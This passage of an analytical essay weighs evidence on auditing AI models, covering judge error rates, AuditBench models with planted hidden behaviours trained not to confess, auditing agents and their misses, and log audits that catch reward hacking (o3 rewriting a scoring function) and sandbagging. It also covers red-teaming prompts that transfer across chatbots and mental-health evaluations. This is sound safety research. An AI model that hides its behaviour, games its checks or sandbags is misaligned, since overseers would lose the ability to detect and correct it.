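Li and colleagues also had to guard against reward hacking. Their basic reward for harmful requests depended on how the target's reply began, so an investigator could earn it even if the rest of the reply was harmless. They therefore added a judge, Llama-3.1 8B, to check whether the replies were harmful. A different grader, based on GPT-4, scored the finished investigator, which is a good precaution because a prompt that fools the training judge won't necessarily fool another one.

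Their experiments on misconceptions and psychiatric symptoms had less separation between roles. The chat version of Llama-3.1 8B was both the target and the judge, and its approval was also the reward for the model that wrote the desired responses. The judge can share a misconception and still score replies correctly, because it only has to decide whether a reply supports a given claim. Misreading replies is a more serious problem. If the judge took any mention of a red cape as support for the claim that red angers bulls, training would favor replies that merely mention a cape, and the final score would count them as successes.

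Taking the best of 25 tries magnifies the effect of a judge's wrong approvals. If a judge wrongly approved 2% of replies, and its errors were independent, it would credit the investigator with finding 40% of the behaviors even if the target never showed any of them.

Gemma 4 31B was both WeirdChat's judge and one of the six tested models, so it will look safer than it is if it overlooks its own failures. Researchers could check for this by having another company's model relabel a sample of responses from all six models, then comparing whether the two judges disagree more about Gemma's responses than about the rest.

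### Five checks

| Check | What to do | Error it catches | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh cases | Test the description on new inputs and new responses | False findings that came from luck in one sample | The judge repeats its mistakes |
| Human labels | Have people label random samples of flagged and rejected responses, without seeing the verdicts | The judge's false alarms and misses | The search never produced the behavior |
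| Second judge | Have a model from another company label the same responses | False alarms and misses peculiar to one judge | Both judges make the same mistake |
| Baseline without the discovery step | Run the same procedure on random material, or the same prompts on another model | False findings that would have come up anyway | The baseline differs in some other way too |
| Repeated runs | Run the whole search again from a different starting sample | Misses by a single run, and findings that depend on one sample | Every run misses the same behavior |

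Human labels are the most informative of these, but they are expensive, and their value depends on which responses people read. If people read 50 randomly chosen flagged responses and agree with the judge on all of them, they can be 95% confident that at least 94% of its flags are correct. Missed cases are harder to check. Suppose a judge correctly flags 50 responses and rejects 10,000, but 50 of the rejected responses also show the behavior. The judge has missed half of all cases, yet a random sample of 100 rejected responses has a 61% chance of containing none of them.

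With a second judge, people can concentrate their reading on the responses where the two judges disagree. They should still read some where the judges agree. VibeCheck's kappa filter removes traits that its two judges score too differently, but it would keep a trait that both scored incorrectly in the same way.

Researchers can use a baseline to test whether the discovery step contributed anything. MultiMon, for example, was compared with random sentence pairs. When researchers find a behavior in a chatbot, they can also send the same prompts to other models. If all of them respond the same way as the target, the behavior is real but not specific to it.

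### An accidental behavior put through the checks

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) had an unplanned opportunity to use most of these checks with *AuditBench*, a collection of 56 models in which they planted hidden behaviors. To find out whether the training had added anything else, they had a language model read 11,060 transcripts of conversations with these models and flag behaviors that nobody had planted.

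One of these failures was easy to reproduce. A model would go on to write the user's next message instead of stopping at the end of its answer. A more specific classifier found this in 2,240 transcripts, and all but five came from models that had gone through the same kind of training. The cause was a bug in the data for that training. In 11.2% of the examples, on average, the model was learning to write a user's message.

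Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran all their experiments. To test the repair, they gave the worst-affected model 20 prompts and sampled 200 responses to each. The classifier flagged 66.3% of responses before the repair and 0.6% after. They read the remaining flagged responses and found they were false alarms. The original model, before any of this training, never showed the behavior.

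The other behaviors the language model had flagged appeared in fewer than 1% of about 17,000 new responses. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that they may have arisen by chance in sampling. That is reasonable for a collection of test models, but a behavior that occurs in 0.5% of responses to some prompt would still be real. A developer preparing to release a model to millions of users would have to sample more responses or risk dismissing a correct finding.

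### Measuring misses with planted behaviors

Researchers can't count the behaviors a search missed unless they know which behaviors the model has. One solution is to train a model to have a chosen behavior and give it to an auditor who doesn't know what that behavior is.

Anthropic tested three auditing agents this way in 2025. One had to discover the secret goal of a specially trained model. Anthropic had earlier set the same challenge for four teams of human researchers, and three succeeded. The agent succeeded in 13% of its runs. It tended to fixate on early hypotheses, so Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and had an outer process combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. If runs succeed independently, ten of them would include at least one correct answer 75% of the time, but the outer process still has to identify it. Anthropic had used this challenge while developing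 the agent, so both rates may be too high.

Another agent wrote tests for behaviors a researcher had named. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models that had the behavior from models that didn't. The remaining agent held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found 7 of 10 planted behaviors. To do so, it produced many potentially concerning transcripts that a person then had to review. This approach reduced misses but increased false alarms.

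An audit should therefore include some models with nothing to find. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person and an auditing agent together examined models that included three saboteurs and two benign models. They identified all three saboteurs, which had not learned to conceal their sabotage, and flagged neither benign model. The result is encouraging but imprecise because there were so few models. An audit that caught each saboteur only 37% of the time would still catch all three about once in 20 attempts.

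AuditBench is large enough to compare methods. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 behaviors, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behavior, they trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 synthetic documents describing fictional evaluations in which the assistant had shown the behavior.

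Many of these models admitted to their behavior when asked. On test prompts, models trained on conversations confessed about 9% of the time, and models trained on documents 51%. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore trained the models not to confess, using two methods. Supervised training had the model imitate answers with the confession removed. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) also penalized the original confessions and worked better. Combining fourteen behaviors, two ways of planting them and two ways of preventing confessions gives 56 models.

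The auditor, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then gave ten guesses about the hidden behavior. A run counted as a success if a judge model decided that any of the ten was right. This measure is lenient, because an agent that always listed flattery and self-promotion would probably get credit for 8 of the 56 models (14%) without talking to any of them.

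Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools. All 13 included ordinary chat, and 12 added another tool. Their overall success rates for nine of the sets were:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, many inputs at once | 58.0% |
| User sampling, many inputs at once | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, many inputs at once | 51.6% |
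| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools, one input at a time | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues raw text instead of answering as an assistant. In user sampling, it writes what a user might say. In prefilling, the agent supplies the first words of the target's answer. The versions at the top of the table use a helper model to write 20 or 100 varied inputs and return all the results together. Honesty steering changes the target's internal activity in a direction associated with honest answers.

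Four other tools, including sparse autoencoders, also used the target's internal activity. No tool that used it performed as well as the top three in the table.

The training method made as much difference as the tools. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents and then given supervised training not to confess, but 22.2% on models trained on conversations and then with KTO. Text completion with many inputs reached 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups of document-trained models. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies an average of about 31% on the models trained on conversations. On the hardest group, 9 of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

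### Why a clue may not lead to the answer

A tool can produce good evidence without helping the agent that uses it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap*. To measure it, they also tested the tools without an investigation, by giving their raw outputs to a judge model and checking whether they pointed to the planted behavior. Some tools that did well in this test gave the agent little help.

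One reason is that the agent underuses its tools. In two-thirds of the runs where it had the one-at-a-time version of text completion, the agent never used it. It also used prefilling badly, often supplying words that the target would probably have said anyway. The versions that run many inputs at once avoid much of this problem because the helper model varies the inputs.

A tool can also draw the agent away from a search that would have succeeded. Petri's summaries helped the agent recognize models that defer to users even when the users are wrong. It succeeded in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using chat alone. But for models that care strongly about animal welfare, its successes fell from 60 with chat alone to 37 with the summaries. After reading the summaries, the agent questioned the target only about a third as often, and in half of these runs it used the questions to test ideas from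 Petri. With honesty steering, targets often claimed to have problems they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

The agent can also have the right evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. One planted behavior was to become much peppier as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but agents took it for sycophancy, or excessive eagerness to please. Another model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, but agents asked generic coding questions instead of checking for this pattern.

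When a clue did help, the agent used it to design a test. One planted behavior was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Under user sampling, the target wrote messages from users who said they worked there. The agent then compared how the target treated users from different companies and identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

Because of this gap, checking only whether an auditing tool's output contains the answer is not an adequate test. Recognizing evidence for a known behavior is much easier than thinking of the behavior in the first place. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve.

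### What auditors miss in agents' logs

Auditors of AI agents often have to work from logs. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, into an attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and spent roughly $400,000 on models to analyze them. It warned that its analysis agents were often unreliable and may have made errors that nobody caught. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so it could miss misconduct that the agent had explained away.

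Hall and Thompson measured this kind of reliability on an earlier set of logs that METR's reviewers had labeled by hand. At a threshold that falsely flagged 5% of harmless logs, the strongest auditors caught nearly all reward hacking and about 80% of sandbagging. In one log, OpenAI's o3 had changed the scoring function so that its work would always pass, and every auditor labeled this as reward hacking, as the human reviewers had. Two recent Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label the logs.

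Catching more cases requires a lower threshold, which produces more false alarms. Hall and Thompson conclude that these auditors are not good enough where nearly every case matters, but are very useful for estimating how common misbehavior is. The reason is that an estimate can correct for known error rates:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If an auditor catches 80% of bad logs, wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and flags 8% of all logs, the true share of bad logs is (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 4%. This estimate is useful even though 60% of the flagged logs are harmless and a fifth of the bad ones go unflagged. But it depends on accurate error rates, which people have to measure by labeling logs from the same source.

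A September 2026 benchmark tested models on a broader task, reproducing an entire human investigation. Researchers had found OpenAI's agents using a message board on an obscure German wiki, and had published a report and the data. The benchmark gave twelve models the wiki's logs, without the investigators' notes, and asked them to work out what had happened and why. Each model's score depended on how many of 38 findings from the human report its own report covered (70%) and on the quality of its summary (30%).

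Opus 5 had the highest average, 51.5%, although it handed over to the older Opus 4.8 partway through some runs. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 29% with 10 minutes and 48.6% with two hours, so lack of time explains part of what it missed. The models also chose to leave out some findings. When they could write 5,000 words instead of 3,000, their coverage rose by 3 percentage points on average, and GPT-6 Astra's rose by 6.

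OpenAI's models were less likely than others to conclude that the agents came from inside an AI company. To check whether this was bias toward their maker, the researchers replaced OpenAI's name and other identifying details with Anthropic's. OpenAI's models still scored much worse than the others on this point, and the comparison showed no statistically significant bias toward any company.

A language model graded the reports, and its scores came within 0.1 of a person's on 26 of 30 findings. The person had already seen the model's scores, so this agreement is weaker evidence than agreement with blind labels would have been. The benchmark treats the human report as the complete answer, so the model being tested gets no credit for a true finding that people overlooked. It also never has to notice that logs are missing and ask for more, as real investigators do.

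### Whether planted behaviors resemble natural ones

Planted behaviors are useful for testing a search because the researcher knows what it should find. Researchers can run an automated auditor on the same model hundreds of times, whereas human auditors can't repeat a challenge once they know the solution. Some evidence suggests that success on planted behaviors carries over to unplanted ones. Anthropic's agent that found 7 of 10 planted behaviors also found behaviors in Claude Opus 4 that nobody had planted, including a "spiritual bliss" state that conversations drifted toward, but we can't tell from this how many others it missed.

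One objection to testing on planted behaviors is that planting leaves traces, which may make these behaviors easier to find than ones that develop gradually from varied training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training changes a small and interpretable part of a model, and their own results also suggest that planting leaves traces. Text completion worked best on models trained on documents, probably because continuing a document resembles their training. User sampling exposed the favoritism toward Anthropic because the target imitated users from its training conversations. A natural habit with no such concentrated source might be harder to expose.

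Researchers also plant behaviors that they can think of and describe in a sentence, so they would not have planted DeepSeek-V4-Flash's habit of answering in Russian when asked about a lifeboat. But in one way planted behaviors may be harder to find than natural ones, because AuditBench's models were trained not to confess their quirks, and most models with natural quirks presumably were not. It is therefore unclear whether AuditBench's success rates overestimate or underestimate how often the same methods would find natural behaviors.

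The ranking of tools is also uncertain, because it can change with how researchers plant and conceal a behavior. On models trained on documents and given supervised training not to confess, tools that used internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained not to confess with KTO instead, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. A tool's success on one kind of planted model is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on a model whose behavior arose naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds of planted model.

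The accidental behavior in AuditBench was natural in this sense, and a routine scan found it. But it appeared in a fifth of the transcripts, so we can infer little from this about how well scans find rare behaviors. Logs that people have labeled, like METR's, are another source of natural cases, but the labels cover only what the reviewers noticed.

Two independent searches can also give a rough estimate of how many behaviors were missed, without planting any, by the method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one search finds 40 behaviors, another finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The second search found 12 of the first search's 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all behaviors, there are about 100 in total, and the two searches together missed about 42. In practice, both searches tend to find the same easy behaviors, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate of what they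 missed too low.

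## How far a discovery holds beyond the models tested

A discovery can pass all these checks and still hold for only one model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the six models in WeirdChat, responds in Russian to a certain message about a lifeboat. That finding doesn't show whether another company's model does the same, whether DeepSeek's next version will, or whether anyone using a product built on the model will ever see this behavior. Each question needs its own evidence. For example, every image generator on the market might fail to draw a cat chasing a dog, but few users would notice because few ask for that picture.

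### CLIP's failures in generators without CLIP

MultiMon found failures by comparing CLIP embeddings, and these failures unsurprisingly reappear in generators that encode prompts with CLIP. Tong and colleagues also tested DeepFloyd, which instead uses T5, a Google language model trained only on text, and DALL-E 3, which uses an encoder that OpenAI has not made public. They gave both generators the same 27 prompts, such as "an empty glass", "a kitchen without refrigerator" and "a cat chases a dog", and judged the images by eye. They report that 70.8% of the prompts failed on DeepFloyd and 69.3% on DALL-E 3.

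Neither percentage matches a whole number of failures out of 27. Nineteen would be 70.4% and eighteen would be 66.7%. The paper lists the prompts without marking which ones failed, so a reader can't recount them. In any case the sample is small. For a share p of n prompts, Wilson's 95% confidence interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

With 19 failures out of 27, this gives a range from 52% to 84%. The two generators are therefore indistinguishable on this test.

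The interval accounts for chance in a random sample, but these prompts were not chosen at random. They came from the figures in the first version of the paper. The researchers made those figures by running MultiMon's pairs through a generator and picking an incorrect output, so every prompt had already failed at least once. Because prompts chosen this way are probably harder than average, 70% likely overstates how often a typical MultiMon prompt would fail on DeepFloyd.

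The selection also makes it hard to tell how completely the failures transferred. A generator draws a different picture each time, and some of the 27 prompts may have failed the first time by bad luck. If the original generators had redrawn all 27 and failed on 80% of them, a 70% failure rate on other generators would mean that nearly all the failures transferred. The 80% failure rate for MultiMon's pairs can't serve as the missing baseline, because a pair counts as a failure when either of its two images is wrong, so the rate for single images could be anywhere from 40% to 80%.

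Some prompts are also hard to judge, such as "a slightly tall building" or "a short pine tree", and each prompt counts for almost 4 percentage points. But DALL-E 3 came out after the first version of the paper, so the researchers can't have picked prompts because DALL-E 3 failed on them. Even the bottom of the interval, 52%, is high for requests as simple as an empty glass. Many of these failures evidently don't depend on CLIP.

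### Failures that come from T5

Trying old prompts on a new system can't reveal failures that only the new system has. Tong and colleagues therefore ran MultiMon again with T5 in place of CLIP, and GPT-4 named eight systematic failures. Several had also turned up with CLIP, including negation, homonyms and swapped roles (a knight fighting a dragon, or the reverse).

Two failures were specific to T5. It gave similar embeddings to sentences that differed only in a pronoun, such as "he" and "they", even though the pronoun changes how many people should be in the picture. It also gave nearly the same embeddings to sentences set at different times of day, such as sunrise and midnight. CLIP has a failure with a similar name, but it concerns whether an event is happening or about to happen. In the examples Tong and colleagues show, DeepFloyd, which uses T5, got both kinds of prompts wrong, while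 Stable Diffusion XL, which uses CLIP, got them right.

T5's eight failures averaged a success rate of 77.3%, compared with about 71% for CLIP's fourteen. This difference doesn't mean that T5 is worse, because the success rate depends on a similarity threshold that the researchers had calibrated on images from CLIP-based generators, and a given cosine similarity can mean different things in different embedding spaces.

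### Shared components or shared training data

When the same prompt fails on Midjourney, DALL-E and Stable Diffusion, Tong and colleagues blame CLIP, a component that these generators probably share. They relate this to *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many systems make the same errors because they rely on similar algorithms or training data. Fixing these failures would be expensive, because once CLIP was corrected, the developers of most generators would have to retrain them on the new embeddings.

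The failures specific to T5 support this explanation, since they appeared in a generator that uses T5 and not in one that uses CLIP. But the two generators differ in more than their encoders, and the evidence is a few selected pictures.

The failures on DeepFloyd and DALL-E 3 need another explanation. Tong and colleagues suggest that the training data of different encoders may have the same blind spots. The generators' own training images could also be responsible. Many of the 27 prompts describe unusual scenes, such as a soccer player throwing the ball, a woman proposing to a man, or a kitchen with no refrigerator. Photographs of the usual scenes are far more common, so a generator trained on them might draw the usual scene even if its encoder had represented the prompt correctly.

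Two systems can share a component without sharing its failures. LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP's image encoder, but it usually distinguished left from right where CLIP, judged by its own similarity scores, almost never did.

An experiment could separate these causes. Researchers would train two generators on the same pictures, one with CLIP and one with T5, and a third with CLIP on different pictures, then give all three the same new prompts. If the two CLIP generators failed on the same prompts and the T5 generator did not, the encoder would be the cause, and a developer could fix the problem by replacing it. If the two generators trained on the same pictures shared their failures instead, replacing the encoder would help little.

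My reading of the existing evidence would be that both causes operate, in unknown proportions.

### Prompts found on one chatbot and tried on others

Li and colleagues ran a similar test on chatbots. They trained an investigator against Llama-3.1 8B to elicit harmful text, then gave its prompts to models it had never queried. They tested 574 exact strings and, separately, 50 harmful requests, taking the best of 25 prompts in each case.

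| Model given the prompts | Exact strings elicited | Harmful requests that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, the original target | 98.8% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 75.8% | 98% |
| GPT-4o (two ways of presenting the prompt) | 9.4% and 10.6% | 16% and 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.9% | 26% |

Harmful requests transferred almost fully to the larger Llama. Exact strings transferred less well, probably because a single different word makes an attempt fail. Meta made both Llama models, so they probably share much of their training. Transfer to the other companies' models was far weaker, and all of these models date from 2024.

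Some of the transfer may have come from the investigator's initial training data rather than from anything specific to Llama. The investigator had first learned to write prompts from a collection of real users' messages. Li and colleagues were concerned that these included people's own attempts to get past safeguards, so they repeated the training with synthetic conversations. The new investigator still succeeded on all 50 requests with the original target and on 88% with the larger Llama, but on at most four requests (8%) with GPT-4o and none with Claude. The earlier successes on those last two models may therefore have come largely from methods that people had already invented.

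A low transfer rate doesn't show that a model is safe, because the investigator was not optimized against that model. A developer who wants to know whether GPT-4o can produce a behavior would have to train an investigator or run a search against GPT-4o, just as Tong and colleagues had to rerun MultiMon on T5.

Li and colleagues tested transfer only for harmful text. Their results on misconceptions (85%) and on behaviors from the psychiatric manual (81%) come from a single model, Llama-3.1 8B. A larger model that knows more might endorse fewer misconceptions, but it would probably be at least as good at playing a hoarder when asked, since that mostly requires following instructions. Both predictions are guesses. Tests of auditing tools have a similar limit, since AuditBench's tools helped on some models with planted behaviors and not on others.

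### The same two models on different prompts

A trait may not carry over from one kind of task to another, even when the models stay the same. In VibeCheck's comparison of Llama 3 with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, the traits predicted which model wrote an answer 77.2% of the time on writing and chat, but 68.7% of the time on science, math and coding. The gap was about the same size with the ready-made list of traits, so VibeCheck's choice of traits can't be the reason. The gap arose because the models' answers to technical questions were more alike.

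Users' preferences also varied with the type of prompt. Humor and expressive emotion were associated with winning the user's vote on writing prompts and losing it on technical prompts, where logical rigor had the strongest association with winning.

An overall score for a trait depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose that the separability of friendliness is 0.5 on writing prompts and 0.1 on technical ones. With equal numbers of each, the overall score is 0.3. For a software company whose prompts are 90% technical, it is 0.14. Both scores are correct, but the company would be wrong to expect a difference as large as the one measured on a general benchmark.

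### Later versions

MultiMon tested image generators released in 2023 or earlier. Newer ones such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX add a T5 text encoder alongside CLIP. T5 can help where it distinguishes two prompts that CLIP encodes almost identically. It should help least with negation and swapped roles, because MultiMon found those failures in both encoders. This would fit *ORCA*'s finding that such failures persist across generations of models.

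A failure can persist in a newer model but become much rarer. For example, a generator that once got a kind of prompt wrong 80% of the time might now get it wrong 5% of the time. To measure the change, a researcher could take MultiMon's description of a systematic failure, have a language model write new pairs from it, and label the new generator's images without knowing which generator made them. New pairs are preferable to the published ones, which may be in the training data.

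GPT-4V scored 38.7% on MMVP, a benchmark built from images that CLIP confuses, but that score dates from late 2023 and shouldn't be taken to describe current models. The benchmark's questions are public, so a higher score today could come from better vision or from training on the questions.

Companies can also change a chatbot without changing its name. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) studied how ChatGPT responds to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. It built on Spiral-Bench, a test in which one language model plays the user for 20 turns and a judge model grades each reply for harmful behaviors, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and helpful ones, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help. The judge rates the strength of each instance from 1 to 3, and *intensity* is the average total of these ratings per turn.

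Spiral-Bench's creator tested ChatGPT-5 through OpenAI's developer interface in August 2025. Kirgis and colleagues tested it in early October through the same interface and under the same model name. Harmful behaviors were roughly ten times as intense as helpful ones in August, but in October the helpful behaviors were more intense by a similar factor.

Fourteen conversations is a small sample, and a difference between the two teams' setups could have produced a false change. But the results for ChatGPT-4o, which both teams also tested, stayed about the same, so a change in the model behind the name ChatGPT-5 is the more likely cause. OpenAI's label for the model ends in "latest", so developers can expect updates, but they can't tell from the label that a finding could reverse in two months.

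An average can also hide progress between versions. In the consumer app, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often over a whole conversation. But ChatGPT-4o did so most around the fourth turn and less afterward, while ChatGPT-5 did so increasingly often as the conversation went on, which is better for a user whose condition is worsening.

A later version of a model may pass an old test and still have the old failure, as Huang and colleagues found when they used EMBER to make Llama-3.1 8B retract correct answers. Developers should therefore rerun the old prompts on each new version and also repeat the search.

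### From simulated users toward real ones

Transluce's mental health evaluation of August 2026 is the most thorough attempt to bring this kind of testing closer to real use. Transluce ran more than 50,000 simulated conversations between 77 model variants and 157 simulated users experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. The variants came from eight developers and were released between May 2024 and July 2026. If the conversations were split evenly, each variant had about four with each user.

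Judge models scored the conversations for 14 behaviors, which Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Seven have a well-understood effect on people in crisis. The other seven are less clear-cut, and some came up only during the evaluation. Transluce checked the judges and the simulated users in several ways, including with human labels.

To make the simulated users more realistic, Transluce needed to know how people talk to chatbots about their mental health. According to Axios' *Study*, a news report on the evaluation, OpenAI and Anthropic scanned users' chats over a set period and sent Transluce anonymized patterns, but no conversations. Transluce has published a dataset based on this information. The dataset describes users of ChatGPT and Claude, so it may represent users of DeepSeek's or Meta's models less accurately.

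The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for their predecessors GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The newest models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. Every model talked to the same simulated users, so differences between users can't explain the improvement, as they could in OpenAI's comparison of real ChatGPT conversations.

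Most of the remaining problems arose when a model treated a user's situation as a practical task. Recent models still helped with creative writing about suicide when details suggested that users were writing about themselves, and they occasionally helped with farewell notes. According to Axios, single replies increasingly combined helpful and harmful behavior, such as encouraging the user to seek support and then supplying the text anyway. A judge that checked only for a mention of a hotline would have passed such a reply.

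Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios that during the research a friend had shared fiction of this kind, written with Claude, about the friend's own suicide. One case is enough to establish that the problem occurs outside simulations, but not to estimate how often.

The simulated rates don't show how often these failures occur in real use. Transluce designed many of the 157 users as difficult edge cases, so a model that reinforced delusions in 36% of these conversations would not necessarily do so with 36% of real users in crisis. The companies' data made the simulated users talk more like real people, but to estimate a rate for real use, someone would also have to know how common each type of user is and weight the conversations accordingly.

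The evaluation also covers only crises. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) points out that most evaluations in this field have concentrated on emergencies, so less is known about ordinary conversations, such as those about everyday stress or a difficult relationship. How a model responds to users in obvious danger may be a poor predictor of how it responds in these ordinary conversations.

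### Developer interfaces and consumer apps

Most evaluators test models through a developer interface (API), which lets a program run thousands of conversations. But most people use an app or website, where the company may add standing instructions, filters, or a memory of earlier chats. OpenAI's app can also switch a sensitive conversation to a different model. A finding made through the API therefore might not hold in the app, even on the same day.

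OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to compare their models inside and outside their apps. Transluce found that the models were not generally safer in the apps, apart from banners that point users to sources of help.

Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide-Related Responses from AI Chatbots through Consumer-Facing Interfaces and APIs*, found a large difference between chatbots' replies through consumer interfaces and through APIs. In February and March 2026, they sent 30 questions related to suicide to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama, 100 times each through both routes. A language model, given no information about the route, classified each reply by whether it answered the question directly. Refusals, referrals to a crisis service and general safety language didn't count as direct answers.

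| Questions | Direct answers through the API | Direct answers in the app |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 77.4% | 62.2% |
| High risk | 80.1% | 48.4% |
| Very high risk | 24.8% | 4.6% |

The row for all questions is the least informative, because a direct answer to a low-risk question may be what the user needs. The gap on the riskier questions is more worrying for developers who build products on the API and assume it includes the app's protections. The study has 30,000 replies but only 30 questions, so its rates are precise for those questions but much less certain for others.

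Both studies may be right. Cantor and colleagues sent single questions, and a filter in an app can catch an obviously dangerous question. Transluce's conversations averaged about 20 messages, and many of the failures it found involved requests that looked harmless without the context. A filter would be less likely to catch those. The studies also tested different models at different times.

Kirgis and colleagues found that whether a model behaves worse through the API or on the website can depend on the model. Their assistants copied messages by hand between a simulated user and ChatGPT's website, and the team compared the results with those from the API, using 56 conversations in all. ChatGPT-4o's harmful behaviors were nearly twice as intense through the API as on the website, where it suggested outside help 40 times as often. ChatGPT-5 showed a smaller difference and behaved slightly worse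 on the website.

As a result, testing through the API overstated the progress from one version to the next. ChatGPT-4o's harmful behaviors were three times as intense as ChatGPT-5's on the website, but the same figures imply a ratio of about six or more through the API. This could affect Transluce's comparison too, because its results for older models come only from the API. The companies had already removed those models from their apps, where Transluce acknowledges they may have behaved differently. Users may therefore have seen a smaller improvement than the drop from 69–82% to 2–36% suggests.

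These results come from 14 conversations for each combination of model and route. The two human graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.52 for the overall intensity of harmful and helpful behavior, although the main findings were the same whichever grader the researchers used. The researchers ran every website conversation in a temporary mode so that one chat couldn't influence the next. But many people talk to a chatbot that remembers them, often for far longer than 20 turns. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that this memory could help reinforce delusions, but their study could not test this.
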